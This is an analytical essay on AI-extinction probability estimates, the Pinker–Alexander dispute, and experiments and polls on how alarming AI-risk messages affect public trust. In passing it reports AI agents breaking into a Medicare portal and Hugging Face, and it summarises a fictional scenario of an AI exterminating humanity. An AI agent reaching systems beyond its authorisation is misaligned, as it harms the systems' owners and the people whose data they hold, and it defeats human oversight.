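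Pinker and Alexander also disagree about what people will do. AI depends on chips that people make and electricity that people generate, which Pinker considers a safeguard. Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a parody in which Rand awards the two men points, describes the disagreement this way. Its Rand complains that they agree about nearly everything else, since both think AI is dangerous, both want governments to regulate it, and neither wants to ban it. This slightly overstates how much they agree. Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down, and Robbins herself reports that he sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research fails.

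### Pinker's earlier predictions

Pinker argues that intelligence isn't a quantity that anyone can extrapolate from animals to dull people to clever people and on to a superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander responds mainly by citing Pinker's record, saying that Pinker has used this argument since 2019 and at each stage doubted that AI would get much cleverer than it already was.

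In 2022, when Pinker and Alexander were arguing by email with several others, GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. Aaronson recalled that Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that the AIs of the day couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question, and by September 2026 OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

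Alexander addresses whether intelligence is a single quantity by citing a 2017 spoof paper, which argued that no machine could be larger than a human because size isn't a single quantity either. A cruise ship is bigger than any man, even though people may disagree about whether a tall thin man is bigger than a short fat one. He also cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on any benchmark.

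Alexander has the stronger argument about how capable AI will become, and Pinker has conceded some of it. Pinker's record is a good reason to discount his views on what AI will never be able to do, but a much weaker reason to discount his views on what goals a capable AI would have. Alexander's good record on AI capabilities likewise lends little support to his figure of one in five.

### The bunkers and the submarines

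*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with the extermination passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others. An AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering the prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides the remaining people are in its way. It infects almost everyone with dormant biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Pinker contrasts this with the paradise just before it, when poverty has ended and the Dow Jones has passed a million. He takes his title from Tom Lehrer's cheerful 1959 song about everyone dying together in a nuclear war.

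The passage is easy to laugh at because it is so specific. Every detail a writer adds to a story makes it more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told. Many people nonetheless find the detailed version more probable, an error called the conjunction fallacy, which Pinker has explained in his own books. Readers persuaded by the drones and submarines should therefore be less persuaded, but finding those details ridiculous tells them little about the chance of extinction by any route, which is what Alexander's estimate covers. *AI 2027* also has a second ending, in which people slow down and keep control.

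Pinker is less careful about the date. He says that Alexander hasn't given one, but that the scenario's most likely year was 2027, then about six weeks away. Most readers will take this as the most likely year for the end of the world. The forecast was for the arrival of human-level AI, and in the passage Pinker had just quoted, people die in 2030.

He accurately reports Alexander's probability of between one in five and one in three, and remarks that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The joke would work with any probability higher than Rubio's.

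### Doom talk and ordinary security

Quillette published Pinker's letter under a line saying that doomerism may be counterproductive. Two days earlier, it had published a more detailed version of that charge, *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, by the cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman (2026). The article begins with an OpenAI agent that got into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, on 18 June. OpenAI told the Australian government twelve weeks later, in an email to Medicare's public inbox. The government found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's health records.

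Korman thinks that doomers make such incidents more likely. They imagine a superintelligence that can, by definition, get round any security control, so the only remedy left is alignment, making an AI that doesn't want to do harm. He quotes an OpenAI researcher who says almost exactly this, and Nate Soares, who fears an AI that could start from almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons. Korman argues that people who think like this "are the risk" because they will neglect the dull work of locking systems down.

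Korman had once been worried himself, after reading Nick Bostrom at Oxford in 2016. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, Shapira asked him why he had changed his mind. Korman expects security failures to do real damage without killing everyone, which would give people time to learn and to stop. He had also posted that the focus on extinction "is going to get people killed".

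The argument works best against someone who is nearly certain that control will fail, because there is little point in security measures that will almost certainly fail too. It is weak against someone who puts doom at 20 per cent. That person thinks doom will probably be avoided, and better security may be part of the reason. Buck Shlegeris, who gave the 20 per cent estimate that alarmed the New York Times, runs Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to escape supervision. Coxon, whom Korman chose as his example, had listed the growing difficulty of monitoring the models among his reasons for resigning. Haste or embarrassment would explain a twelve-week silence at least as well as a belief in doom.

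Other security specialists were ruder. Marcus Hutchins, who found the kill switch that slowed the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017, made a video saying that doomers were distorting his profession's priorities. Shapira, in *My Back & Forth with Marcus Hutchins on X*, says that Hutchins mocked the interview with Korman by quoting a sentence Shapira had never said, and then refused to discuss how to stop "your imaginary god machine". This is one side's account. But Hutchins also wrote that he doesn't believe superintelligence is physically possible, and someone who thinks that will find a p(doom) of 1 per cent as silly as one of 99 per cent.

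The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that the risk goes up when people pay so much attention to doom forecasts and panic, because frightened people freeze or give more power to undeserving people who promise safety. Her worry is plausible, and it is a reason to care how large the stated numbers are, since few people would panic over a forecast of 0.4 per cent.

### Numbers without data

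Pinker calls p(doom) figures "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins singled out. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued at length in July 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways of estimating one. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does with fires in similar houses, but there are no past cases of a technology killing everyone. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does with an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory exists for superintelligence. The third, personal judgement, is the only one left.

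Some people's judgement has a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that the record carries over to rare events, because the usual scoring rules hardly punish a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. The Brier score is one such rule. A forecaster who says *f* when the true probability is *p* loses, on average,

(*f* − *p*)²

more than one who says *p*. Someone who says 1 per cent when the truth is 1 in 10,000 is wrong by a factor of a hundred and loses about 0.0001. Someone who says 60 per cent when the truth is 50 loses 0.01, which is a hundred times as much. A superforecaster could therefore be hopeless at tiny probabilities and keep an excellent score. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the strength of figures that reasonable citizens can reject, and should look for policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible.

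After Evan Hubinger estimated the risk at more than 10 per cent, Gold, an engineer in San Francisco, complained that a number from the head of alignment science sounds to journalists like an expert measurement. Epidemiologists in the pandemic had earlier outbreaks and known biology to work from, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and Hubinger left college in 2019. Gold thinks it is reasonable to warn people and explain how things could go wrong, but "wildly irresponsible" to attach a made-up probability. He also recommended an essay by another engineer, Bryan Cantrill, who objected to technologists spreading such fear at all. Gold's complaint about missing data also applies to Geoffrey Hinton and all 1,580 researchers whose answers Alexander cited in October, though his complaint about youth doesn't apply to Hinton or most of those researchers.

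Véliz compares two published forecasts. In 2023 nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, and a group of superforecasters put extinction by AI at 0.38 per cent by 2100. She concludes that predictions are all over the place "because we are clueless". The higher figure covers an extra century and includes disasters short of extinction, which explains some of the gap, though hardly all of an eightyfold difference. Véliz still makes an estimate of her own when she says the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

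Other sceptics give explicit numbers. Shapira reports in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that the podcast host Prakash Narayanan put his p(doom) by 2050 at "literally zero". Narayanan also saw a 5 per cent chance that humanity would by then have replaced every human body with a silicon one, but apparently didn't count that as doom.

### What a number is good for

People who fear AI doom also argue about whether p(doom) means anything. One LessWrong member who is very worried about superintelligence called the term hopelessly vague and reported meeting people who say their p(doom) is roughly zero because they expect AI to spare a few thousand humans for study while killing the other 99.999 per cent.

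The same critic thinks estimates become less useful when people share them. Suppose two people are guessing how many beans are in a jar, and the first writes 1,000. The second would have guessed 5,000 but sees the first guess and writes 3,000. The written guesses average 2,000, while the independent ones would have averaged 3,000, because the first guess has counted twice. Hinton does something similar when he lowers his own figure out of respect for others' opinions. He may be wiser to act on the adjusted figure, but anyone who averages it with the opinions that moved him counts those opinions twice.

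The critic's remaining objection is that a bare probability leaves out what people can do to change the outcome. A man who tells his wife there is an 8 per cent chance of divorce may raise the chance by saying so. Some people give a low p(doom) only because they expect humanity to see the danger and slow down, and listeners then take the low figure as a reason not to act.

In the comments, Shapira defended the question he asks every guest. More than a third give answers outside the range from 10 to 90 per cent, or won't answer, and he finds that their views on policy often follow from their responses. He understood the debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball much better once Tegmark said above 90 per cent and Ball said below 0.1 per cent. Another commenter pointed out that "I'm worried about AI risk" is no less vague than "50 per cent". A third had noticed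 that many safety researchers are cheerful and call the risk only "high", as a climate scientist might, and that only asking for a number reveals that some of them expect to die. The critic replied that people can tell when words are vague, but may exchange percentages without noticing that they mean different things.

That is a good reason to say what the number refers to but a poor reason to withhold it, because the decision still has to be made. If a safety rule would reduce the world's welfare by 1 per cent and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, a minister who rejects it because of that loss is acting as though the risk were below 10 per cent, even if she never names a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor would have her choose measures that are worthwhile whatever the risk. That is sensible, but Alexander's international slowdown isn't such a measure. It would be a large net loss if the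 risk were negligible, so somebody has to judge whether it is.

### 99, 20 and 0.4 per cent

Yudkowsky puts the probability of AI doom at 99.5 per cent, Alexander at 20 per cent and the superforecasters at 0.4 per cent. Nobody has observed such an event, but the lack of evidence weakens some of these estimates more than others.

In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with some odds and multiplies them by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely that evidence is if doom is coming than if it isn't. The table shows how strong the evidence must be to reach each estimate from two possible starting points.

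| Starting point | To reach 0.4% | To reach 20% | To reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 249 to 1 against doom | 4 to 1 against doom | 99 to 1 for doom |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 to 1 for doom | 250 to 1 for doom | 99,000 to 1 for doom |

Someone who thinks of superintelligence as a new and cleverer species might start near even odds of doom, and would need little evidence to reach 20 per cent but a great deal to reach 0.4 per cent. Someone who thinks of it as one more invention, after thousands that didn't kill everybody, might start at 1 in 1,000 or lower, and could reach 0.4 per cent more easily than 20 per cent. Much of the disagreement between Alexander and Pinker is in effect about which starting point to use. But reaching 99 per cent takes strong evidence from either one, so the complaint that there is no evidence counts most against near-certainty.

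Moderate estimates are hard to refute. Suppose three people forecast extinction by a certain date, and the date passes with everyone alive. The person who said 99 per cent had given this outcome a 1 per cent chance. The one who said 20 per cent had given it 80 per cent, and the one who said 0.4 per cent had given it 99.6 per cent, so the outcome hardly distinguishes between these two forecasts. Critics who want testable forecasts have more reason to be dissatisfied with Alexander than with Roman Yampolskiy, who at least gave a specific forecast of 99.9 per cent within a century.

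Little of the ridicule in these exchanges depended on anyone's near-certainty. Pinker's two favourite targets were the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom made famous, and a scenario by Kokotajlo, who puts the risk at 70 to 80 per cent, and Alexander, who puts it at 20 to 33 per cent. Gold was objecting to an estimate of 10 per cent. Philip Ball dismissed the same figure in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, writing that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". The jibes about men with unconventional lifestyles draw on the community that Yudkowsky founded, but they would work as well against a member who put the risk at 3 per cent.

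Korman's complaint is different, since it has force only against people who are nearly sure that control will fail. The economist Noah Smith's complaint is different too. He isn't mocking anybody's worry, because he shares some of it, and he had just raised his p(doom) about tenfold from 0.1 per cent. In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, he told his host, Shapira, that Shapira and Yudkowsky had achieved "nil" in getting governments to make AI safer, because they talk to politicians as if they were on LessWrong, and that this "anti-works". Smith was blaming their manner at least as much as their numbers. He inferred that their manner was counterproductive because governments had done little, but governments might have done little anyway.

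## Experiments on dire messages and extreme allies

Nobody can rerun the past three years without Yudkowsky and Shapira to see whether governments would have done more about AI risk, but experimenters can make similar comparisons on a small scale. They show an alarming message or an extreme ally to randomly chosen people and compare their answers with those of people who saw something else.

### Two predictions

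The worry that alarm could backfire predates ChatGPT. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, listed "alarmism" among the ways society might lose the ability to discuss AI risk sensibly. They wrote that if people raised too many concerns that "on reflection turn out to have been unreasonable", the whole subject could come to seem inflammatory, which they called a "cry wolf" effect. They took the idea from the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who had threatened volunteers with electric shocks, called off the threat, and measured how much less the next warning frightened them.

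The rival prediction comes from the study of protest. In 1984 the sociologist Herbert Haines reported that moderate American civil rights groups had received more money from outsiders as militant groups became more prominent. He used the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's extreme members affect its moderate ones. The effect can help or harm the moderates, and his evidence suggested that it had mostly helped, because they seemed easier to work with than the militants.

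An experiment could compare the two predictions by splitting a large audience in half. One half would hear only a researcher who puts the chance of AI doom at 10 per cent. The other half would first hear somebody who puts it at 99 per cent, and then the same researcher. The second half should trust the researcher less than the first if extreme claims discredit the cause, and more if extreme allies make moderates look reasonable. The two halves might also trust her equally.

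Strictly speaking, crying wolf also requires a false alarm, and events haven't shown Yudkowsky's main claim to be false. A listener who laughs at it today and then ignores the researcher is instead showing what psychologists call assimilation, commonly known as guilt by association.

Even when alarms prove false, the evidence that they weaken later warnings is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates. An increase of one standard deviation in the rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed people in the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an unnecessary evacuation order had little effect on how people responded to the next one. All these warnings came from public authorities that issue them routinely. Forecasts of AI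 doom come from many people who disagree with one another, so one forecaster's mistake would damage the others' credibility only if the public thought of them as a single source, which calling them all doomers encourages.

### Headlines, a lecture and focus groups

Two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), ran the largest experiments on AI doom. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their tests of the claim that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms. In three surveys between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite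 real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

People who read headlines about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than did people who read nothing. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, it was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests. The headlines had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In the second study, they seemed to reduce the expected impact of those harms by 0.42 points out of 10, but in the third it rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance.

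These headlines slightly raised belief in catastrophe. If most people found talk of extinction ridiculous, the headlines should have lowered that belief or left it unchanged. However, participants answered immediately, so the experiments can't detect a reaction that builds over years of hearing such claims. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't vary how likely the headlines made extinction sound, or ask whether participants trusted the people who warn about it.

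Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, also found that a single reading could change people's minds. They mainly studied whether describing AI systems in human terms affects readers' views, and among 718 readers it made little or no difference. To check that their method could detect a change, they gave another 97 people three articles about catastrophic dangers, including a warning that AI may soon rival nuclear weapons. Those readers' views changed substantially. A text's claims about AI seem to matter much more than whether it describes AI in human terms.

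One small study involves a speaker who is nearly certain of doom. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, reports how a Harvard audience responded to a talk by Soares in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin put objections to him for about 35, and the audience then asked questions. Eighty-nine people completed surveys both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

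These results are weak evidence against the idea that near-certainty repels everyone who encounters it. The audience had chosen to hear a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there was no comparison group, and one of the authors was the speaker. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they would include anyone who left because Soares annoyed them.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) instead asked people to choose between messages. They showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. From this and other research, the researchers conclude that campaigns built on catastrophe may be "difficult, or even counterproductive".

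The experiment supports "difficult" much better than "counterproductive", because a message can be the least compelling of six and still persuade people. Each theme had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence could lower a theme's rating, as happened with mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues partly explain the weakness of extinction messages with terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of death defend their existing beliefs more fiercely. They think a title like that of Yudkowsky and Soares's book triggers this defence. But when 21 laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments with more than 2,000 participants, in a project called Many Labs 4, they found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised them.

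*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* comes closest to comparing messengers. Engagious (2026), an American company that tests political messages, ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which participants registered their reactions as they listened. In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei do. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the script described how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and the idea of a future catastrophe no longer sounded like scaremongering to them.

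Engagious published no figures, and the second script differed from the first in other ways. For example, it included an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood. Still, Musk, Altman and Amodei have all given fairly moderate estimates, and half of the audience dismissed them. Participants also supported the six proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who wanted only those rules might not need to mention p(doom).

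People who reject warnings about extinction give similar reasons. In Rethink Priorities' survey report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, on the one-sentence statement of 2023, the most common reason was that other problems matter more. Another 23.4 per cent of the explanations rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8 per cent held that people would stay in control of it. People could give these reasons without having heard of Yudkowsky, but their explanations can't show that he had no influence, because people often don't know why they find an idea silly.

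### How extreme a number can be

No published experiment appears to have varied the stated probability of AI extinction, or the confidence with which a speaker warns of it, and measured the effect on trust in people with moderate estimates. For the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field randomly assigned 111 AI experts one of four readings, from a sober essay by Stuart Russell to a vivid near-future scenario, and asked for their opinions before and after. But the readings differed in both writer and style, so the effects of the two can't be separated. With about 28 experts per reading, the survey could also reliably detect only very large differences, of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more.

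A 1966 experiment on sleep gives some idea of how people might respond to extreme numbers. The psychologists Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko gave students versions of an essay on how much sleep young adults need, each arguing for a different number of hours a night, from eight down to zero. Some students believed that a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist had written it, and others that the director of a YMCA had. The more extreme the recommendation, the further students moved towards it, until it became too extreme to take seriously. That happened only at zero hours for the physiologist, and below three for the YMCA director.

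Something similar may be true of p(doom). Suppose a listener starts at 5 per cent and moves a share *w* of the way towards a speaker's estimate, where *w* is the weight she gives that speaker. A speaker who says 20 per cent moves her by 15*w* points, and one who says 99 per cent moves her by 94*w*. So the near-certain speaker moves her more unless she gives him less than about a sixth (15/94) of the weight she gives the moderate one. The Harvard audience moved about a seventh of the way from its starting average to 95 per cent, which shows that listeners can discount a speaker heavily and still raise their estimates.

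On this reasoning, Geoffrey Hinton might have moved the public further with an estimate of 99 per cent than he did with 10 to 20 per cent, while the same estimate from a stranger might have no effect. But this reasoning covers only how far people follow the extreme speaker, not whether they come to trust moderate speakers less. The best evidence on that question comes from other movements.

### Radical groups and their moderate allies

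Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the first, about 1,100 participants read about an animal rights group. Depending on the version, the group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals for food, and its methods ranged from peaceful marches to blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks with the blood of slaughtered animals. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

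The second experiment, with about 1,650 people, did the same for the climate movement. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of them within one year. It either organised peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones at employees' cars. The table gives average support for the moderate group, which the researchers measured on a longer scale in the second experiment.

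| What participants had first read about | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate demands | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical tactics, moderate demands | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Moderate tactics, radical demands | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, radical demands | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Participants disliked the radical groups but liked the moderate group more after reading about radical tactics. The gain was small, about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. Simpson and colleagues think a group that lobbies and holds peaceful demonstrations looks less radical next to people who throw stones, so participants find it easier to identify with.

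Radical demands did not have this effect. They made participants in the first experiment identify slightly more with the moderate group, but they did not significantly change support for it in either experiment. This result is more relevant to AI, because Yudkowsky and Soares have radical beliefs and demands but pursue them by writing books and giving talks. Yudkowsky wants governments to threaten airstrikes on data centres, which is a radical demand, not a tactic he uses himself. If people react to AI doom as they do to climate change, his views should make moderate researchers look neither better nor worse.

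In the climate experiment, support averaged about 71 points. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the effect of radical demands on support between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 3. The experiment could therefore have missed a small loss, but a large one is unlikely, at least under those conditions.

The experimental conditions favored moderates, as Simpson and colleagues point out. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easy to see. Someone who laughs at a doom prediction on a podcast and reads about a cautious researcher months later may remember only that AI people predict the end of the world. Nor did anyone claim to participants that the two groups were really one. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to moderates to shrink, and perhaps reverse, if a movement's opponents can persuade the public that they are.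 Andreessen tried this in 2023, when he attributed Yudkowsky's demand for airstrikes to a movement in which he had included Hinton.

Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson and two colleagues tested the effect during a real campaign. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent several days blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 1,400 people for the researchers before the protests and again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group not involved in the blockade, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth than before.

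The gain was 2.6 percentage points, but there was no control group, so something else in the news could have produced part of it. Like the previous study, this one concerns a tactic rather than a prediction. Some AI protesters have also used radical tactics, but critics have focused far more on Yudkowsky's predictions.

A radical group may help its moderate allies without helping their cause. The moderate group gained supporters in Simpson and colleagues' experiments, but neither experiment showed that radical tactics changed people's broader attitudes, such as their worry about animals or the climate, their willingness to eat less meat, or their support for climate policies.

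The missing experiment on AI would be cheap to run. Participants would read a statement by a researcher with a p(doom) of 10 per cent, either alone or after a statement by someone whose p(doom) is 99 per cent, and then rate the researcher and her proposals. A third group could read the researcher's statement after a newspaper column mocking the near-certain speaker, because many people encounter such speakers this way. To detect an effect as small as the one from radical tactics, the experimenters would need about 800 people in each group. The total would be roughly half that of Hoes and Gilardi's third study.

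### Gloomy messages about the climate

The most famous evidence that dire messages backfire is a pair of small experiments by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, two of the three researchers who later studied radical flanks. In 2011 they reported giving 97 Berkeley students an article on global warming that ended either with catastrophe or with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just, and that people mostly get what they deserve, became more sceptical about global warming after reading the catastrophic version. The version with solutions made students less sceptical. In the second experiment, 45 people from across the United States unscrambled sentences and then watched alarming videos. Those whose sentences suggested that the world is just were more sceptical afterwards than the others and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

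Feinberg and Willer's explanation is that a story in which innocent children suffer for what others did contradicts the belief in a fair world, and some people reject the story to keep the belief. This could apply to AI, since Yudkowsky wrote in TIME about a small girl who might not grow up. But the experiment had only 45 people in two groups, so only a very large difference would have been distinguishable from chance, and small experiments that find one usually overstate it. Feinberg and Willer also did not vary how sure anyone was of the outcome. Their hopeful version differed from the gloomy one by offering a solution, and Yudkowsky and Soares also offer one, a treaty. By this account, a speaker who gives a p(doom) of 10 per cent and no plan might put people off more than one who gives 99 per cent and a plan.

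A far larger study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2024. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and an international team tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" text, which presented scientific facts in a way meant to frighten or sadden readers. It increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 per cent, more than any other method. Participants could also have real trees planted by doing a dull task, picking out particular numbers from a page of them. None of the eleven methods made people spend more time on this task, and several made them spend less.

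The gloomy messages had small effects, mostly on people who weren't already sceptical about climate change, so they persuaded few opponents. If the same is true of AI, a frightening message should spread quickly among people who are already uneasy but lead to little work or money. Jacob Coxon's thread did spread quickly, but the number of views doesn't show what anybody did afterwards.

This may not apply to AI, for two reasons. First, nearly everyone in those countries had heard of climate change and most had an opinion about it, whereas newcomers to AI risk may be easier to move in either direction, as the Harvard audience suggests. Second, the gloomy text described the findings of a large scientific consensus, while the claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone is a minority view, and some readers will know that.

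### Confidence before and after a check

Research on witnesses and advisers bears most directly on near-certainty, because it varies how sure a speaker sounds. In 2007 Elizabeth Tenney, Robert MacCoun and two colleagues asked volunteers to judge witnesses in an imaginary trial. One witness was confident about everything she said, and another was confident about one point but unsure about a second. The volunteers found the first witness more credible until they learned that both had been wrong about the second point, and then their preference reversed. The first witness's mistake made them doubt the rest of her testimony, while the witness who had admitted her doubt lost little credibility.

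Sunita Sah, Don Moore and MacCoun found the same thing with advisers in 2013. Confident advisers who turned out to be wrong lost credibility when people could see their record. When the record was unavailable or cost money to look up, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were right. People were also less interested in buying the record of an adviser who sounded sure.

Nobody can check anyone's track record on superintelligence, so by these results Yudkowsky's certainty should help him for now, and his critics' certainty should help them. But jurors have no reason to find a witness's claim strange before hearing it, whereas most people first react to a prediction of human extinction with disbelief. Confidence helps a speaker who makes an ordinary claim, but it may not help one whose claim sounds implausible.

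Moderates don't seem to lose credibility by using numbers. In 2018, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons published eleven studies, with 4,806 participants, in which advisers forecast uncertain events such as sports results. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they had no objection to advisers who gave a probability or a range. When they had to choose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick one who gave uncertain advice than one who claimed to know the outcome. Gaertig and Simmons concluded that advisers benefit from speaking confidently but not from pretending to be certain. A researcher could apply this to AI by saying "I put it at about one in ten, and here is why" without repeated apologies.

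Sports results arrive within hours, and the participants knew that nobody can be sure of them. Listeners may be less comfortable with a probability of extinction, since many don't accept that such a number means anything. Still, the participants preferred an honest probability before anyone knew the result, which is encouraging for people with moderate estimates.

Some claims about AI can be checked before any superintelligence exists, and most of these include dates. If 2027 ends without human-level AI, careful readers of *AI 2027* will know that its authors' median estimates were later than 2027. People who remember only the title will think a confident prediction failed, and Tenney and MacCoun's results suggest they would then doubt the authors' other claims. None of these experiments tested whether they would also doubt a researcher who had never given a date.

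## Public opinion and politicians since 2023

An experiment measures what people think minutes after reading something, while polls cover the years in which Americans heard Yudkowsky, his critics and the moderates. But the polls have no comparison group that heard only the moderates. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare. Only YouGov seems to have asked Americans the same question about extinction over several years.

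### One question over three years

YouGov asks people how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, five days after TIME published Yudkowsky's article (YouGov, 2023), and asked again that November (YouGov, 2023). The marketing site MarketingProfs reported the figure for late 2024, YouGov (2025) gave two for 2025, and YouGov (2026) published another in April 2026. The table leaves out a result from autumn 2026, which YouGov summarised separately for liberals and conservatives.

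| When | People asked | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

A poll of 1,100 people has a margin of error of about four points, so two such polls need to differ by nearly six points before the change is probably real. By that standard, concern fell between 2023 and late 2024, recovered by mid-2025 and then stayed level until spring 2026. The April 2023 poll had three questions, while the April 2026 poll seems to have asked about extinction only after asking about deepfakes, surveillance and lost jobs, which could have raised or lowered the concern people reported.

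YouGov didn't ask this question before the TIME article, so nobody can measure the article's effect directly. The nearest substitute is Pew Research Center's (2026) more general question, asked since 2021, of whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported a ten-point rise in the share who named AI as a top threat to human survival, after six years of tracking. Between Pew's two surveys, ChatGPT spread, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the open letter, the TIME article and the one-sentence statement all appeared. The growth in concern therefore can't be attributed to the article, although it happened in the same months that Yudkowsky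 first reached a mass audience.

Pew's figure has hardly moved since, at 51, 50 and 52 per cent in the next three years. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years, but concern among younger adults is still climbing, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in September 2025, between YouGov's readings of 43 and 45 per cent. That difference is far too small to mean anything, and even a bestseller reaches well under one per cent of American adults. In a YouGov poll for Yahoo News a month later, 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). This doesn't show a rise, because YouGov's regular question is about concern, not likelihood. Other news may also have affected the answers. The Yahoo poll ran from 23 to 27 October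 (Android Central, 2025), and on 22 October the Future of Life Institute had published a call to prohibit superintelligence, signed by Geoffrey Hinton and by Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

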